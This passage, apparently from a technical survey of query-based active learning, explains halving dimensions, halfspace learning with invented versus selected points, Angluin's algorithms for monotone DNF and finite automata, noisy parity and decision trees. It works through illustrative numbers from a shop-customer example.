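⌈log N / log(1/λ)⌉ questions, where λ = max{(1 + c\*)/2, (k + 1)/(k + 2)}.

For 1,024 price limits, λ is 2/3 and the bound is 18 questions. The method takes 10, and Nowak acknowledges that the constant may not be the best possible.

The proof uses each part of the condition in turn. If no question splits the remaining rules at all evenly and c\* is small, then a clear majority of the rules accept one input and a clear majority refuse another. A chain of k-neighbors connects the two inputs, and the majority must flip somewhere along it. Each step changes the label under at most k rules, so a clear majority can flip in one step only if few rules are left. The learner can then eliminate those rules one at a time with few questions.

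Single-point rules are 2-neighborly, so they easily satisfy the second part. They don't satisfy the first, because each rule rejects every string but one. Their c\* is 1 − 2/N, so the bound is about N ln N questions, more than trying every string would take.

Mussmann and Liang (2018) point out in *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* that the second part can also fail when the class is easy to learn. They study rules that could describe a customer who refuses any meal containing a disliked ingredient. If the customer dislikes one or two of 100 possible ingredients, there are 5,050 possible rules. Adding garlic to an empty plate changes the label under 100 of them, so k is at least 100 and Nowak's bound exceeds 860 questions. Mussmann and Liang's weaker condition allows neighboring inputs to get different labels under many rules, as long as some further question can split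 any group of those rules reasonably evenly. Their bound for this customer is 38 questions, and the log₂ N minimum is 13.

### Infinite classes

Most classes of practical interest, such as halfspaces, have infinitely many rules, so the learner usually has to accept a small error, and it needs unlabelled draws to know which inputs matter. Wang and Dughmi reduce this to a finite problem by having the learner draw m unlabelled inputs, with m of order (d/ε) log(1/ε) for VC dimension d. With high probability, any two rules that agree on this sample differ on less than ε of future inputs, so the learner only has to work out the sample's labels. If it can do that with a number of questions proportional to log m, that number grows only like log(1/ε), as it does for binary search.

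When the questions must come from the sample itself, the ETD on a sample of m inputs equals the smaller of m and the star number, so the star number determines what a pool learner can do. To cover membership queries, Wang and Dughmi first tried an obvious extension, the *synthesized teaching dimension*, which is defined like the ETD on the sample but allows the inputs used to narrow down the sample's labels to lie anywhere. It gives the right result on familiar classes. For halfspaces in d dimensions it is at most d·2^d however large the sample, and for intervals it is at least m − 1.

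It fails, however, on a class that Wang and Dughmi constructed for the purpose. The inputs are points in a square, and each of the rules f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on accepts the points on or below its own curve. Each curve is flat except for one triangular bump, so it has four straight pieces. As the index n increases, the flat part rises very slightly, and its exact height identifies n. The rules come in blocks, and over the course of block k the bump cycles through k positions 2ᵏ times.

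A teacher who knows n needs to show only two labelled points, one just below the flat part and one just above it, so close together that no other rule's flat part runs between them. Labellings that no rule produces also need at most two labels, so the synthesized teaching dimension is at most 2.

A learner has to find n, or at least the bump. Suppose future inputs are k equally common points, one inside each possible bump of block k and above the flat part. Exactly one of them is a "yes", and the learner must find it to get an error below 1/k. Testing the positions one at a time takes about k questions. The learner can also find n by binary search on the height of the flat part, but the block has k·2ᵏ rules, so this takes about k + log₂ k questions. Stopping the search early doesn't help, because any long run of consecutive rules contains every bump position about equally often.

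Combining the two approaches doesn't help either. Wang and Dughmi prove that after t tests of either type, the learner names the right position with probability at most (t + 1)/k + (2^(t+1) − 1)/(k·2ᵏ). Any query in the square counts as at most two tests, so with 1,000 positions, a learner that makes 125 queries succeeds at most about a quarter of the time. The number of queries needed grows in proportion to 1/ε.

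The majority-vote argument fails here because it halves the number of rules, whereas the learner needs to halve the number of labellings of the sample. The k points have only k possible labellings, but k·2ᵏ rules produce them, and halving that many rules down to one takes more than k rounds. A pool learner can treat all rules that label its sample identically as one rule, but a learner that asks about outside inputs can't, because those rules may label those inputs differently.

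### Is efficient halving necessary?

Wang and Dughmi then define two measures that take this into account. The *adaptive identification complexity*, AIC(m), is the number of questions that a single strategy needs in the worst case to determine the labels of any m given inputs. The strategy may use earlier answers but, unlike a teacher, can't depend on the target. If AIC(m) grows like log m, the class is learnable with about log(1/ε) labels. But AIC almost restates the problem, since computing it requires finding the best strategy.

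The *synthesized halving dimension*, SHD(m), is the number of questions, all fixed in advance, that is enough to rule out at least half of the labellings that the remaining rules give to m inputs. It must be enough for any m inputs and any set of rules that might still be possible. The definition doesn't refer to a strategy. SHD(m) is 1 for price limits. In *How Many queries are Needed to Learn One Bit of Information?*, Simon had earlier defined a similar halving dimension for equivalence queries, alone or combined with membership queries.

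SHD counts labellings rather than inputs whose labels the learner already knows, because the second count can be misleading. Suppose a hidden ten-bit string determines the label of each of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, according to whether the two strings both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. The learner can also ask for each hidden bit directly. After learning eight bits, it has narrowed 1,024 possible rules to four but can label only 256 strings with certainty, even though two more questions would give it all the other labels.

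If SHD(m) stays below a constant, the learner can keep halving and finishes in about log m questions, since a class of finite VC dimension gives m inputs only polynomially many labellings. Wang and Dughmi conjecture the converse, that any infinite class with AIC(m) of order log m has a constant SHD. They reason that each answer carries at most one bit, so a learner that finishes in about log m questions can't waste many of them, and one would expect a substantial reduction every few questions.

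The uninformative questions could all come first and make the later ones possible. Wang and Dughmi show that this happens in a family of finite classes. In everyday terms, one item is hidden in one of n catalogues, each with 2ⁿ items. The learner can ask whether a given catalogue is the right one. It can also ask for any binary digit of the item's number within a given catalogue, but the answer is always "no" if the catalogue is wrong. At most n questions find the catalogue and n more find the item, so with ten catalogues, 20 questions identify one item among 10,240. But the first few questions eliminate very little, because a "no" rules out at most one catalogue, which is a tenth of the items when there are ten catalogues. Halving the possibilities takes about n/2 questions.

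This doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns a single infinite class. Combining all the finite classes into one infinite class doesn't refute it either. A sample could then contain one item from each of m different classes. An answer about one class gives no information about the others, so the learner would need on the order of m questions.

Wang and Dughmi have proved a special case. If AIC(m) ≤ log₂ m + B for every m and some constant B, then SHD(m) ≤ 2^(B+2) − 1. When N labellings are still possible, the assumption guarantees a strategy that tells them apart within log₂ N + B questions. The strategy might ask at most 2^(B+2) − 1 different questions in its first B + 2 rounds, and the learner can ask all of these at once. The strategy then has at most log₂(N/2) rounds left, which can distinguish at most N/2 labellings. For price limits B is 1, so the theorem gives a bound of 7 questions,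 although 1 is enough.

However, the assumption is very restrictive. AIC is at least the log of the number of labellings, so the theorem covers only classes that give m inputs at most 2^B · m labellings. It does not cover even lines in the plane, which can label m points in about m² ways.

The conjecture still appears to be open as of early December 2026. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) gives a related result for problems with many possible labels, where the learner asks whether an input's label belongs to a chosen subset. Its upper bound on the number of examples grows with the square of a dimension of the class, or linearly with that dimension if the allowed questions can always split the candidate labels into parts of similar size. For membership queries, Wang and Dughmi suggest that many familiar classes may have a constant SHD because they are homogeneous,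 meaning that learning a rule within a small region is about as hard as learning it everywhere. They have not yet found a precise version of this property that would guarantee efficient halving.

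## Halfspaces: where made-up points beat selected ones

So far, the ten-feature customer has accepted every offer that beats the average one. A choosier customer accepts an offer only when its weighted total exceeds some higher cutoff. The boundary of this rule is still flat but no longer passes through the average offer, so the rule is a halfspace with an *offset*. If the cutoff is so high that the customer accepts only one offer in a hundred, a learner may have to ask many questions before it gets a "yes", and the number depends on which offers it may ask about.

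### A thousand offers on a circle

Two features are enough to show the difficulty. Draw a circle of radius 1/4 in the middle of a unit square and space 1,000 offers evenly around it. Because the circle curves, a straight line can cut off any one of these offers and leave the other 999 on its far side. Suppose the customer accepts exactly one of the 1,000. A learner that can ask only about these offers is back with the delivery times and may need 999 labels. (This is why the star number of halfspaces is infinite from two dimensions up.)

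Dasgupta published this lower bound in 2004. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* adds that the bound holds for any n distinct points on a circle. The points can all lie on a short arc, so knowing roughly how the customer weighs the two features doesn't help the learner.

A learner that may ask about any point in the square needs about a dozen questions. It asks about points on a second circle with twice the radius, which just fits inside the square. A line that cuts a single offer off the small circle cuts off a third of the large one, so four evenly spaced points on the large circle give at least one "yes" and at least one "no". The learner then searches between a neighboring "yes" and "no" for the place where the answer changes. Only 250 of the 1,000 possible lines cross the large circle in that quarter, and eight more questions, each halving the remaining lines, find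 the right one.

In the shop example, a customer who accepts only the most extreme offer of a certain kind would also accept even more extreme ones. Those are easier to find because the customer accepts them over a wider range of directions.

### Points in any arrangement

The even spacing made that search easy. If two offers lie extremely close together, a learner that keeps halving distances may need many questions to separate them. In Wang and Dughmi's argument for the plane, the learner settles a fixed share of the remaining points in every round, without measuring distances.

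The argument uses two facts. First, if the customer gives the same answer at every corner of a convex shape, that answer holds everywhere inside it. Second, every finite set of points in the plane has a *centerpoint*, a location such that any halfplane containing it also contains at least a third of the set.

In each round, the learner draws a square around the remaining points, centered on their centerpoint, and asks about its four corners. If three corners get the same answer, the triangle between them covers half of the square, including the centerpoint, so the learner can infer the labels of at least a third of the points. Otherwise two neighboring corners, say the top two, get "yes" and the other two get "no".

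The learner next asks about the centerpoint and the midpoints of the left and right sides. Suppose the centerpoint gets a "no". If both midpoints do too, the whole bottom half is "no". If only the right midpoint does, "no" answers surround the bottom right quarter, so that whole quarter is "no". The learner can tilt the axes beforehand so that every quarter holds a fair share of the points. Wang and Dughmi count at most seven questions per round, which settle the labels of at least a twelfth of the points.

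The number of questions therefore grows like log n, though with a large constant. If the learner asks about the last 80 or so points one by one, the guarantee comes to roughly 280 questions for 1,000 points and 840 for a million. A pool learner could need nearly all million labels. (One line of the paper gives pool-based learning a logarithmic rate for halfspaces in dimension d. This is a misprint for dimension 1, where halfspaces are just price limits. From two dimensions up the rate is 1/ε.)

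A square centered on the centerpoint may extend beyond the original square. If the learner has to stay inside the original, it can ask about the original four corners once, and then in each round ask about the centerpoint and the four points where the two tilted axes meet the sides. A straight boundary always leaves at least one of the four quarters entirely on the centerpoint's side, and the learner can tell which one from the answers.

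### More than two features

Wang and Dughmi's result also holds in higher dimensions, though they don't know whether their proof extends that far. Geometers had worked on the same question for over 35 years under the name *point location*. Since a halfspace can split n points in d dimensions in about n^d ways, the minimum is on the order of d log n questions. The best earlier method needed about d² log n. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Point Location and Active Learning*, closed most of this gap. For any distribution, their learner needs on the order of d · log²d · log(d/(εδ)) membership queries.

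The learner estimates how far each point lies from the boundary, as a multiple of the distance of some reference point. This works for points well away from the boundary but fails for points very close to it. To limit the failures, the learner first stretches the data so that the points don't crowd into any one direction. This does no harm, because a stretched halfspace is still a halfspace. The learner then needs only about k questions to label a fraction k/d of the points, for some k that depends on how many points lie close to the boundary. It repeats this on the remaining points, and the questions from all the rounds add up to the total number needed.

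To handle an offset, the method adds an extra feature to every offer and sets it to 1. In the enlarged space the boundary passes through the origin, but the learner may need to ask about an offer x whose extra feature is some other number α. No such offer exists, so the learner asks about x/α instead and reverses the answer if α is negative. When α is close to 0, x/α is very far from any real offer. The bound therefore assumes that the learner can ask about points anywhere in space.

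### Where the learner may ask

Other papers prove that a learner may need about 1/p questions to find one example of the smaller class, where p is that class's share of the examples offered. This holds even for learners that invent inputs. The papers with logarithmic results allow questions in different places, which explains the apparent contradiction.

*The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2019) lets the learner ask about any point in the region the data come from, but no others. The region is a ball, or a disc in two dimensions. A straight line can cut a thin cap off the edge of a disc, and N such caps fit around the rim without overlapping. If the customer accepts only the offers in one cap, each "no" rules out at most one cap, so the learner may need about N questions to find it.

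On a square, four questions are enough, because a weighted total is always highest at a corner, so a customer who accepts anything in the square accepts at least one corner. The table gives the number of questions needed to guarantee a "yes" when offers are spread evenly over the region and the learner must stay inside it.

| Region | Customer accepts 1 in 100 | Customer accepts 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
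| Circle (the rim only) | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Disc | about 9 | about 190 |
| Square | 4 | 4 |

The disc is much easier than the circle because a thin cap covers a long stretch of the rim relative to its area, so the number of caps grows only like the cube root of 1/p. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett show that a learner can match this rate by asking about evenly spaced points on the rim. If all the answers agree, the boundary cuts off at most a negligible cap. If they don't, the learner uses binary search to find the two points where the boundary crosses the rim.

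With d features, the number of caps grows like (1/p)^((d−1)/(d+1)). The exponent is 1/3 for two features, 0.82 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred, so with many features, learning on a ball is nearly as hard as learning on its surface.

Squares also lose their advantage as features are added. Suppose an offer has ten features, each between 0 and 1, and the customer wants a particular extreme on each. A feature's score rises from 0 at the unwanted extreme to 1 at the wanted one, and the customer accepts if the ten scores add up to more than 9.5. This rule is a halfspace that accepts only a small region around one corner of a ten-dimensional cube. The cube has 1,024 corners, and the regions around them don't overlap, so a learner that asks only about points inside the cube may need 1,023 questions, as with Angluin's one-string rules.

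Ten questions are enough if the learner can ask about points outside the cube. For each feature in turn, the learner sets that feature to 6, far beyond its maximum, and the other nine to 1/2. The customer's rule accepts the offer if the customer wants that feature at 1 and refuses it if the customer wants it at 0. Nearly all of the reduction in questions depends on the rule still applying to offers that make no sense.

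### Gaussian data: a product becomes a sum

*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) compares selected and invented questions for offers whose features follow independent bell curves. A learner that chooses from m random offers needs on the order of d/(p log m) labels to bring its error below p/2. A learner with membership queries needs on the order of min(1/p, 1/ε) + d·polylog(1/ε), where polylog is some fixed power of the logarithm.

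Apart from logarithms, the first expression multiplies d by 1/p and the second adds them. With 100 features, a customer who accepts 1 offer in 100, and ε somewhat below p, that means around 10,000 labels against around 200. These figures omit constants and logarithms, which matter at this size. In a pool of 100,000 offers, the factor log m alone would reduce the 10,000 to about 900, while the powers of log(1/ε) would raise the 200. With 10,000 features and a customer who accepts 1 offer in 10,000, the figures are 100 million and 20,000, and the logarithms are less likely to offset the difference.

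The product arises because random offers in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other. A pool learner gets its first "yes" after about 1/p labels. This indicates that the customer likes offers pointing in roughly the same direction, but the pool contains hardly any, so finding the next "yes" takes nearly another 1/p labels, and so on. The learner needs about d liked offers before their average points clearly in the direction of the customer's weights.

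The proof must also account for the learner's many "no" answers, which might contain useful information. Diakonikolas and colleagues do this by counting the possible patterns of answers. If a learner finds k accepted offers within r questions, the "yes" answers can fall among the questions in at most "r choose k" ways, and each way corresponds to k particular offers. A randomly chosen customer accepts k nearly perpendicular offers with probability of about p^k. Multiplying this probability by the number of ways shows that success is very unlikely unless r is at least about k/p. The argument works for k up to about d/log m, a limit that falls as the pool grows because a larger pool contains more offers that resemble each other. A pool that is exponentially large in d covers the space so well that choosing from it is almost as good as inventing offers.

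At 100 features the effect is still fairly weak. In a pool of 10,000 offers, the one that best matches the first accepted offer has about an 8 percent chance of being accepted, compared with 1 percent for a random offer. A careful pool learner would use this and probably need far fewer than 10,000 labels. With 10,000 features, the best match has only a 1.3 percent chance, so finding one accepted offer barely helps the learner find another.

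In the simplest case, a learner that can invent offers needs to find only one accepted offer to get a rough direction. It makes many small random changes to that offer and asks about each result. An accepted offer usually lies close to the boundary, so many of the changed versions fall on each side. Averaged together, the accepted changes point in the direction of the customer's weights. About d log(1/ε) of these questions give a rough direction, and each later round of about d questions narrows the remaining angle by a constant factor.

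This algorithm also tolerates some wrong answers. Its error is at most O(opt) + ε, where opt is the error of the best halfspace. This is weaker than the agnostic goal of opt + ε from earlier sections, which is computationally hard to reach here, even with queries, if the learner must output a halfspace. The constant in O(opt) can be large, because the step that picks the final rule from a list of candidates may by itself multiply the error by ten. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a customer whose best-fitting rule is wrong on 5 percent of offers.

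### The cost of the first "yes"

The 1/p term in the query bound comes from the queries needed to find that first accepted offer. Without noise, the learner could avoid most of these queries by asking about offers extremely far from the average, as on the large circle, because far enough out the customer accepts offers in about half of all directions.

Diakonikolas and colleagues reject this approach as too fragile. Nearly all Gaussian offers with 100 features lie at a distance of about 10 from the average, and fewer than one in 10³⁵ lies beyond 20. If a customer answers arbitrarily beyond 20 and perfectly everywhere else, the error rate is too low to detect, but every far-off question gets a useless answer. Even this little noise confines the learner to the region where the data lie, which is close to a sphere. The count of disjoint caps then applies again, so the 1/p term can't be reduced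 by much.

If the learner can obtain a small number of random examples from the smaller class, on the order of polylog(1/ε), it needs only about d·polylog(1/ε) queries in total. A shop might have such examples in its sales records, as offers the customer accepted. With 100 features and a customer who accepts 1 offer in 100, having them saves about half of the 200 questions. If the customer accepts 1 in 10,000, it saves 10,000 out of 10,100. The examples should be a random sample of what the customer accepts, because all the later questions stay close to them and the customer's answers might be unreliable near a hand-picked example.

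In Valiant's original model, the final rule must never accept an input that the true rule rejects. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) finds that halfspaces are learnable in this model with random positive examples and membership queries together, but not with either alone.

### When selection is already enough

If the boundary passes through the average offer, the customer accepts half of all Gaussian offers, so finding the first "yes" takes very few questions. In *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012), Balcan and Long proved that in this case selection needs only about d log(1/ε) labels for log-concave data, about as many as query by committee needs for evenly spread directions.

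Inventing offers can't improve on this by more than a constant factor. About (1/ε)^(d−1) halfspaces through the origin differ from each other by more than ε, so the log₂ N minimum is on the order of d log(1/ε) questions. *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* (2026) gives this argument for Gaussian data and also covers learners that choose their questions at random or output a rule that isn't a halfspace.

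The membership-query method in *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (Kelner, 2020) supports this. It first asks about each feature separately to learn the sign of its weight. The weights that remain possible form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. Each further question cuts the simplex through the midpoint of its longest edge and discards one side. For ten features and an error of 1 percent, Kelner's bound is about 400 questions. The formula for the stream learner gave 340, without its constants.

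The offset is only part of the explanation. Sharma points out that for halfspaces through the origin only the direction of an offer matters, so a pool can replace invented offers only if its directions are suitably spread. If each of the 1,000 offers on the circle is given a third feature that always equals 1, planes through the origin can separate any one of them from the rest, and a pool learner again needs up to 999 labels. Selection does well on Gaussian data because the boundary passes through the center and the offers point in all directions.

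A designer who can't invent offers and has badly placed ones may still know something about the customers. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* considers a learner that knows D possible sets of weights, one of which is right, but doesn't know the cutoff. With n offers, running a separate binary search for each set takes about D log n labels in total. The paper's method combines the searches, so that a few questions either eliminate one set of weights or remove a constant fraction of the unlabelled offers. It needs on the order of D + log n labels, however the offers are arranged. For 20 possible sets of weights and 1,000 offers, that is about 30 labels instead of 200, again ignoring constants.

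## Procedures for learning formulas and automata

A learner that makes up its own examples needs fewer labels to learn a halfspace. For rules built from yes-or-no conditions, making up examples often saves computing time instead, because the learner can test one part of the rule at a time.

### Building a formula term by term

Suppose a shop sells a machine with six optional extras: delivery (A), installation (B), a warranty (C), training (D), spare parts (E) and financing (F). A customer accepts any package that includes A and B, or that includes B, C and E. This rule is an OR of ANDs, which is called a formula in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), and each AND is called a *term*. The formula is *monotone* if no term requires an extra to be missing, so adding extras never turns a "yes" into a "no".

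Angluin's 1988 algorithm learns any monotone DNF exactly, using equivalence and membership queries. The learner starts by proposing that the customer refuses everything. When it receives a package that it wrongly predicted the customer would refuse, it removes the extras one at a time, asks each time whether the customer would still accept, and puts the extra back if the answer is "no". The extras that remain form a term, which the learner adds to its rule.

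| Question | Answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule "refuse everything"? | No, ABCDEF is acceptable | Start removing extras |
| BCDEF? | yes | Leave out A |
| CDEF? | no | Keep B |
| BDEF? | no | Keep C |
| BCEF? | yes | Leave out D |
| BCF? | no | Keep E |
| BCE? | yes | Leave out F, add the term BCE |
| Is the rule "BCE"? | No, ABDF is acceptable | Start removing extras |
| BDF? | no | Keep A |
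| ADF? | no | Keep B |
| ABF? | yes | Leave out D |
| AB? | yes | Leave out F, add the term AB |
| Is the rule "AB or BCE"? | Yes | Stop |

One pass through the extras is enough, because an extra that the customer insists on in a large package is also necessary in any smaller one. The term is new, since the package that led to it contains none of the terms already found. The learner's rule never accepts a package that the customer refuses, because all its terms come from the true formula. For a formula with m terms over n extras, the learner therefore needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. With 20 terms and 100 extras, the limits are 21 and 2,000.

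The packages returned by equivalence queries are essential for learning with few queries. Angluin considers customers who accept any package containing both items of some pair, and who also accept one secret combination of one item from each pair. With ten pairs, there are 1,024 possible secrets. If the customer says whether a proposed rule is right but gives no counterexample, the learner may need 1,023 queries. With counterexamples, it needs at most 12 equivalence queries and 220 membership queries.

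### Replacing equivalence queries with random examples

A real customer can hardly confirm that a formula with 20 terms describes their preferences exactly. Angluin's substitute is to test each proposed rule on random labelled examples. If one of them contradicts the rule, it serves as the counterexample. If none does, the learner accepts the rule and stops. For the i-th test, the learner draws

qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) examples.

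A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of offers passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)^qᵢ, which is at most δ/2ⁱ. These probabilities add up to at most δ, however many tests there are. Any algorithm that learns exactly from equivalence and membership queries therefore becomes a PAC learner that uses random examples and membership queries.

With 100 extras, 20 terms, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test uses up to 369 examples and the twenty-first up to 1,755. All 21 tests together use at most 22,300, and the learner also asks up to 2,000 membership queries. It usually needs fewer examples, because each test ends at the first contradiction. The learner uses most of the labels to check the rule and uses the membership queries to construct it.

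About 139,000 random examples alone would also contain enough information, but finding a formula that fits them is difficult. The number comes from the general bound for finite classes, since there are at most 2²⁰⁰⁰ monotone formulas with 20 terms over 100 extras.

Monotonicity doesn't help a learner that has only random examples. Servedio describes how to turn any DNF into a monotone one by treating "no financing" as an extra that is present exactly when financing is absent. An efficient learner for monotone formulas could then learn all formulas. For polynomially many terms and arbitrary distributions, the best running time in Servedio's survey is exponential in roughly the cube root of n. The conversion fails when the learner can ask questions, because it might ask about a package with both "financing" and "no financing", which the original customer cannot evaluate.

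Formulas that require some variables to be false are harder to learn, even with membership queries, because changing a variable from true to false can turn a "no" into a "yes". For a formula with k terms over n variables, the basic method without membership queries takes time on the order of nᵏ. In 1992, Blum and Rudich used membership queries to reduce this to a polynomial in n and 2ᵏ. Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues made the first improvement since then in *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025), replacing 2ᵏ with 2^√k, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

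Their learner uses membership queries to find a *stem* for each term, which contains all but at most 2k of the term's conditions. It then fits a weighted vote over features that each combine a stem with a few further conditions. A list of features fixed in advance would have to work for all k-term formulas, so it would need a number of features exponential in k. By choosing its questions, the learner can build a much shorter list for the formula it is learning.

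### Learning a machine with hidden states

Some rules depend on the order of events, such as which sequences of messages a program accepts. A *finite automaton* describes such a rule. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed number of states, and accepts the string if the last state it reaches is an accepting state. Angluin's algorithm L\*, published in 1987, learns the smallest automaton for the rule from membership and equivalence queries.

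The learner can't see the states, but it can show that two strings lead to different ones. If adding the same ending to both strings gets different answers, the automaton must have been in different states before the ending. L\* keeps these answers in an *observation table*. Each row stands for a beginning, each column for an ending, and the entry records whether the automaton accepts the beginning followed by the ending. The main rows represent the states found so far. For each main row, the table also has extension rows, which add one symbol to the row's beginning and show where that symbol leads.

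The learner can read an automaton off the table once two conditions hold:

- The table is *closed* if every extension row matches some main row. If one doesn't, it has reached a new state, and the learner makes it a main row.
- The table is *consistent* if any two main rows that match still match after the same symbol is added to both. If they don't, the learner adds a column with an ending that tells them apart.

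Suppose the automaton accepts a string of 0s and 1s when the number of 1s is a multiple of three. The learner starts with the empty string as its only main row and adds no endings to the strings it asks about. The answers are "yes" for the empty string and 0, and "no" for 1. The row for 1 matches no main row, so the learner makes 1 a main row and asks about 10 and 11. Both answers are "no", and the table now gives an automaton with two states that accepts only strings without a 1.

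An equivalence query returns the counterexample 111, which the true automaton accepts. The learner adds 111 and its beginnings to the main rows. The rows for 1 and 11 match, since both answers are "no". But adding a 1 to each string gives 11, which gets a "no", and 111, which gets a "yes", so the learner adds the ending 1 as a column.

| Main row | No ending | Ending 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
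| 1 | no | no |
| 11 | no | yes |
| 111 | yes | no |

The four rows have three different patterns, one for each state. Each extension row matches one of these patterns, and the next equivalence query confirms the automaton. The run takes 14 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

Strings that lead to the same state get the same row, so the table can't have more distinct rows than the automaton has states. Each counterexample adds at least one distinct row, so learning an automaton with n states takes at most n equivalence queries. The running time is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample. Servedio credits this approach with leading to algorithms for many other classes, including decision trees.

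### Why L\* needs both kinds of query

An automaton with only n + 2 states can check a password by accepting a single string of n bits. A learner with only membership queries has to guess the password, which can take 1,048,575 questions for 20 bits, as with Angluin's one-string rules, even if the learner knows that the automaton has 22 states. A single equivalence query proposing an automaton that rejects everything would reveal the password.

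Equivalence queries alone don't suffice either, though this is harder to prove. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) proves this for both automata and DNF formulas, using a teacher that always finds a counterexample that eliminates very few possible rules.

Suppose there are 10,000 extras, and the customer's formula is monotone with 100 terms of ten extras each. The learner proposes a formula with at most 1,000 terms. If one of its terms requires fewer than 100 extras, the teacher returns the package with only those extras. The proposed formula accepts this package, but almost every possible customer refuses it, because it is unlikely to contain all ten extras in any of the customer's terms.

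Otherwise, every proposed term requires at least 100 extras, so some extra appears in at least 1 percent of the terms. Removing that extra from the full package makes all those terms fail. The teacher can repeat this on the remaining terms until the package no longer satisfies the proposed rule, which takes about 690 removals. Almost every possible customer still accepts the package because it contains more than 9,300 extras. In both cases, the counterexample eliminates at most about one in 10¹⁸ of the possible formulas.

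The proof needs no unproved assumption about computation, but it does assume that the learner proposes formulas of moderate size. A learner that could propose the majority vote of all remaining formulas would halve their number with every counterexample, but that vote may have no compact formula and may be infeasible to compute. Angluin also notes that the result doesn't rule out efficient PAC learning, where examples come from a distribution rather than an uncooperative teacher.

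### Parity functions and wrong answers

A *parity function* depends on a hidden set of features and outputs "yes" when an input has an odd number of them. Few customers decide this way, but parity functions clearly show the difference between the number of labels needed for learning and the computing time needed.

If all the answers are correct, choosing the questions gains almost nothing. The learner can ask about inputs that have one feature each, and every "yes" identifies a member of the hidden set. This takes n questions, which is the log₂ N minimum because there are N = 2ⁿ possible sets. With uniformly random inputs, about n + 2 examples are usually enough. Each label gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about which features are in the set. Gaussian elimination, which solves the equations by adding them together, then finds the set quickly.

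If each answer is wrong with probability 10 percent and there are 100 features, about 300 random labels still contain enough information to identify the true parity. It disagrees with about 30 of them, and the chance that any of the other 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 parities disagrees with 45 or fewer is below one in 100,000. But checking every parity would take far too long, and Gaussian elimination no longer works, because adding equations also combines their errors. The sum of 50 equations is correct with probability only 0.500007.

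In 2003, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published a method that finds small groups of equations whose sum leaves only one unknown, then takes a majority vote over many groups. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) explains that the method needs 2^Θ(n/log n) examples and about as much time. It is still the fastest general method in Servedio's survey, but it uses far more labels than are needed to determine the answer. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists. According to *Beyond LWE* (2026), the problem is equivalent to decoding a random linear code with random errors, and cryptographers have based encryption on its difficulty.

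With membership queries the same problem is easy. The learner picks a random input, changes one feature and compares the two answers. If the answers are correct, they differ exactly when that feature is in the hidden set. At 10 percent noise, one comparison is right 82 percent of the time. The learner can take 29 random inputs, change each of the 100 features in turn, and decide by majority vote whether each feature is in the set. It asks 2,929 questions and finds the whole set with about 99.6 percent probability. It never repeats a question, so the method works even if the respondent would make the same mistake when asked the same question again.

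Comparing pairs can fail if someone places the errors deliberately and more than a quarter of the answers are wrong. Goldreich and Levin found a method in 1989 that works whenever the parity matches noticeably more than half of the answers. A parity's *advantage* is the fraction of inputs on which it matches the answers minus the fraction on which it doesn't, so a parity that matches 60 percent of the answers has an advantage of 0.2. The squares of all 2ⁿ advantages add up to 1, which means at most 25 parities can have an advantage of 0.2 or more.

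The learner finds these by dividing the parities into groups, first by whether they include feature 1, then by whether they include feature 2, and so on. At each step, it estimates the sum of the squared advantages in each group and discards any group whose sum is clearly below 0.04. At most about 25 groups can survive a step, so 100 features require roughly 5,000 estimates instead of a search through 2¹⁰⁰ parities.

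Membership queries make the estimates possible. After r steps, the learner queries pairs of inputs that agree on every feature after the r-th and are otherwise random. With 100 features and r = 1, two random examples agree on the other 99 features with probability 2⁻⁹⁹, so a learner with only random examples would almost never get such a pair.

### Decision trees and few relevant features

A rule that depends on only a few of the available features, such as a customer's complicated rule based on ten of 1,000 yes-or-no features, is called a *junta*. Servedio uses juntas to illustrate how much membership queries help. Given one accepted and one refused offer, the learner changes one to match the other on half of the features where they differ, then asks whether the customer would accept the result. Either answer leaves the learner with an accepted and a refused offer that differ on half as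 many features. After about ten questions, only one differing feature is left, so it must matter to the customer. Finding all ten features takes about 100 such questions. The learner also has to ask about the 1,024 combinations of those features, and random examples or equivalence queries must supply suitable starting offers. Without membership queries, the known methods for arbitrary distributions essentially try all of the roughly 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten features.

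A *decision tree* classifies an example by checking one feature at a time. Each result determines which feature to check next, until the path reaches a leaf labeled "yes" or "no". With membership and equivalence queries, a learner can identify a tree exactly in time polynomial in the number of features n and the number of leaves s. From random examples, the fastest known algorithm takes n^O(log s) time.

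Whether decision trees can be learned in polynomial time from random examples was listed for years as an open question. Vardi (2026) gave a conditional answer in November, in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*. The result assumes that *learning with errors*, a relative of noisy parity that uses arithmetic modulo a larger number, takes nearly exponential time. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn trees with up to n leaves from random examples under every distribution, even if it may output any kind of rule. Under the stronger of two versions of the assumption, the n^O(log n) method for these trees is close to the best possible. The assumption concerns the standard form of learning with errors, whereas the quantum algorithm described in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) solves structured variants.

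If the assumption holds, membership queries make an otherwise infeasible computation feasible. This is stronger evidence than comparing the best known algorithms, since someone could still find a better one.

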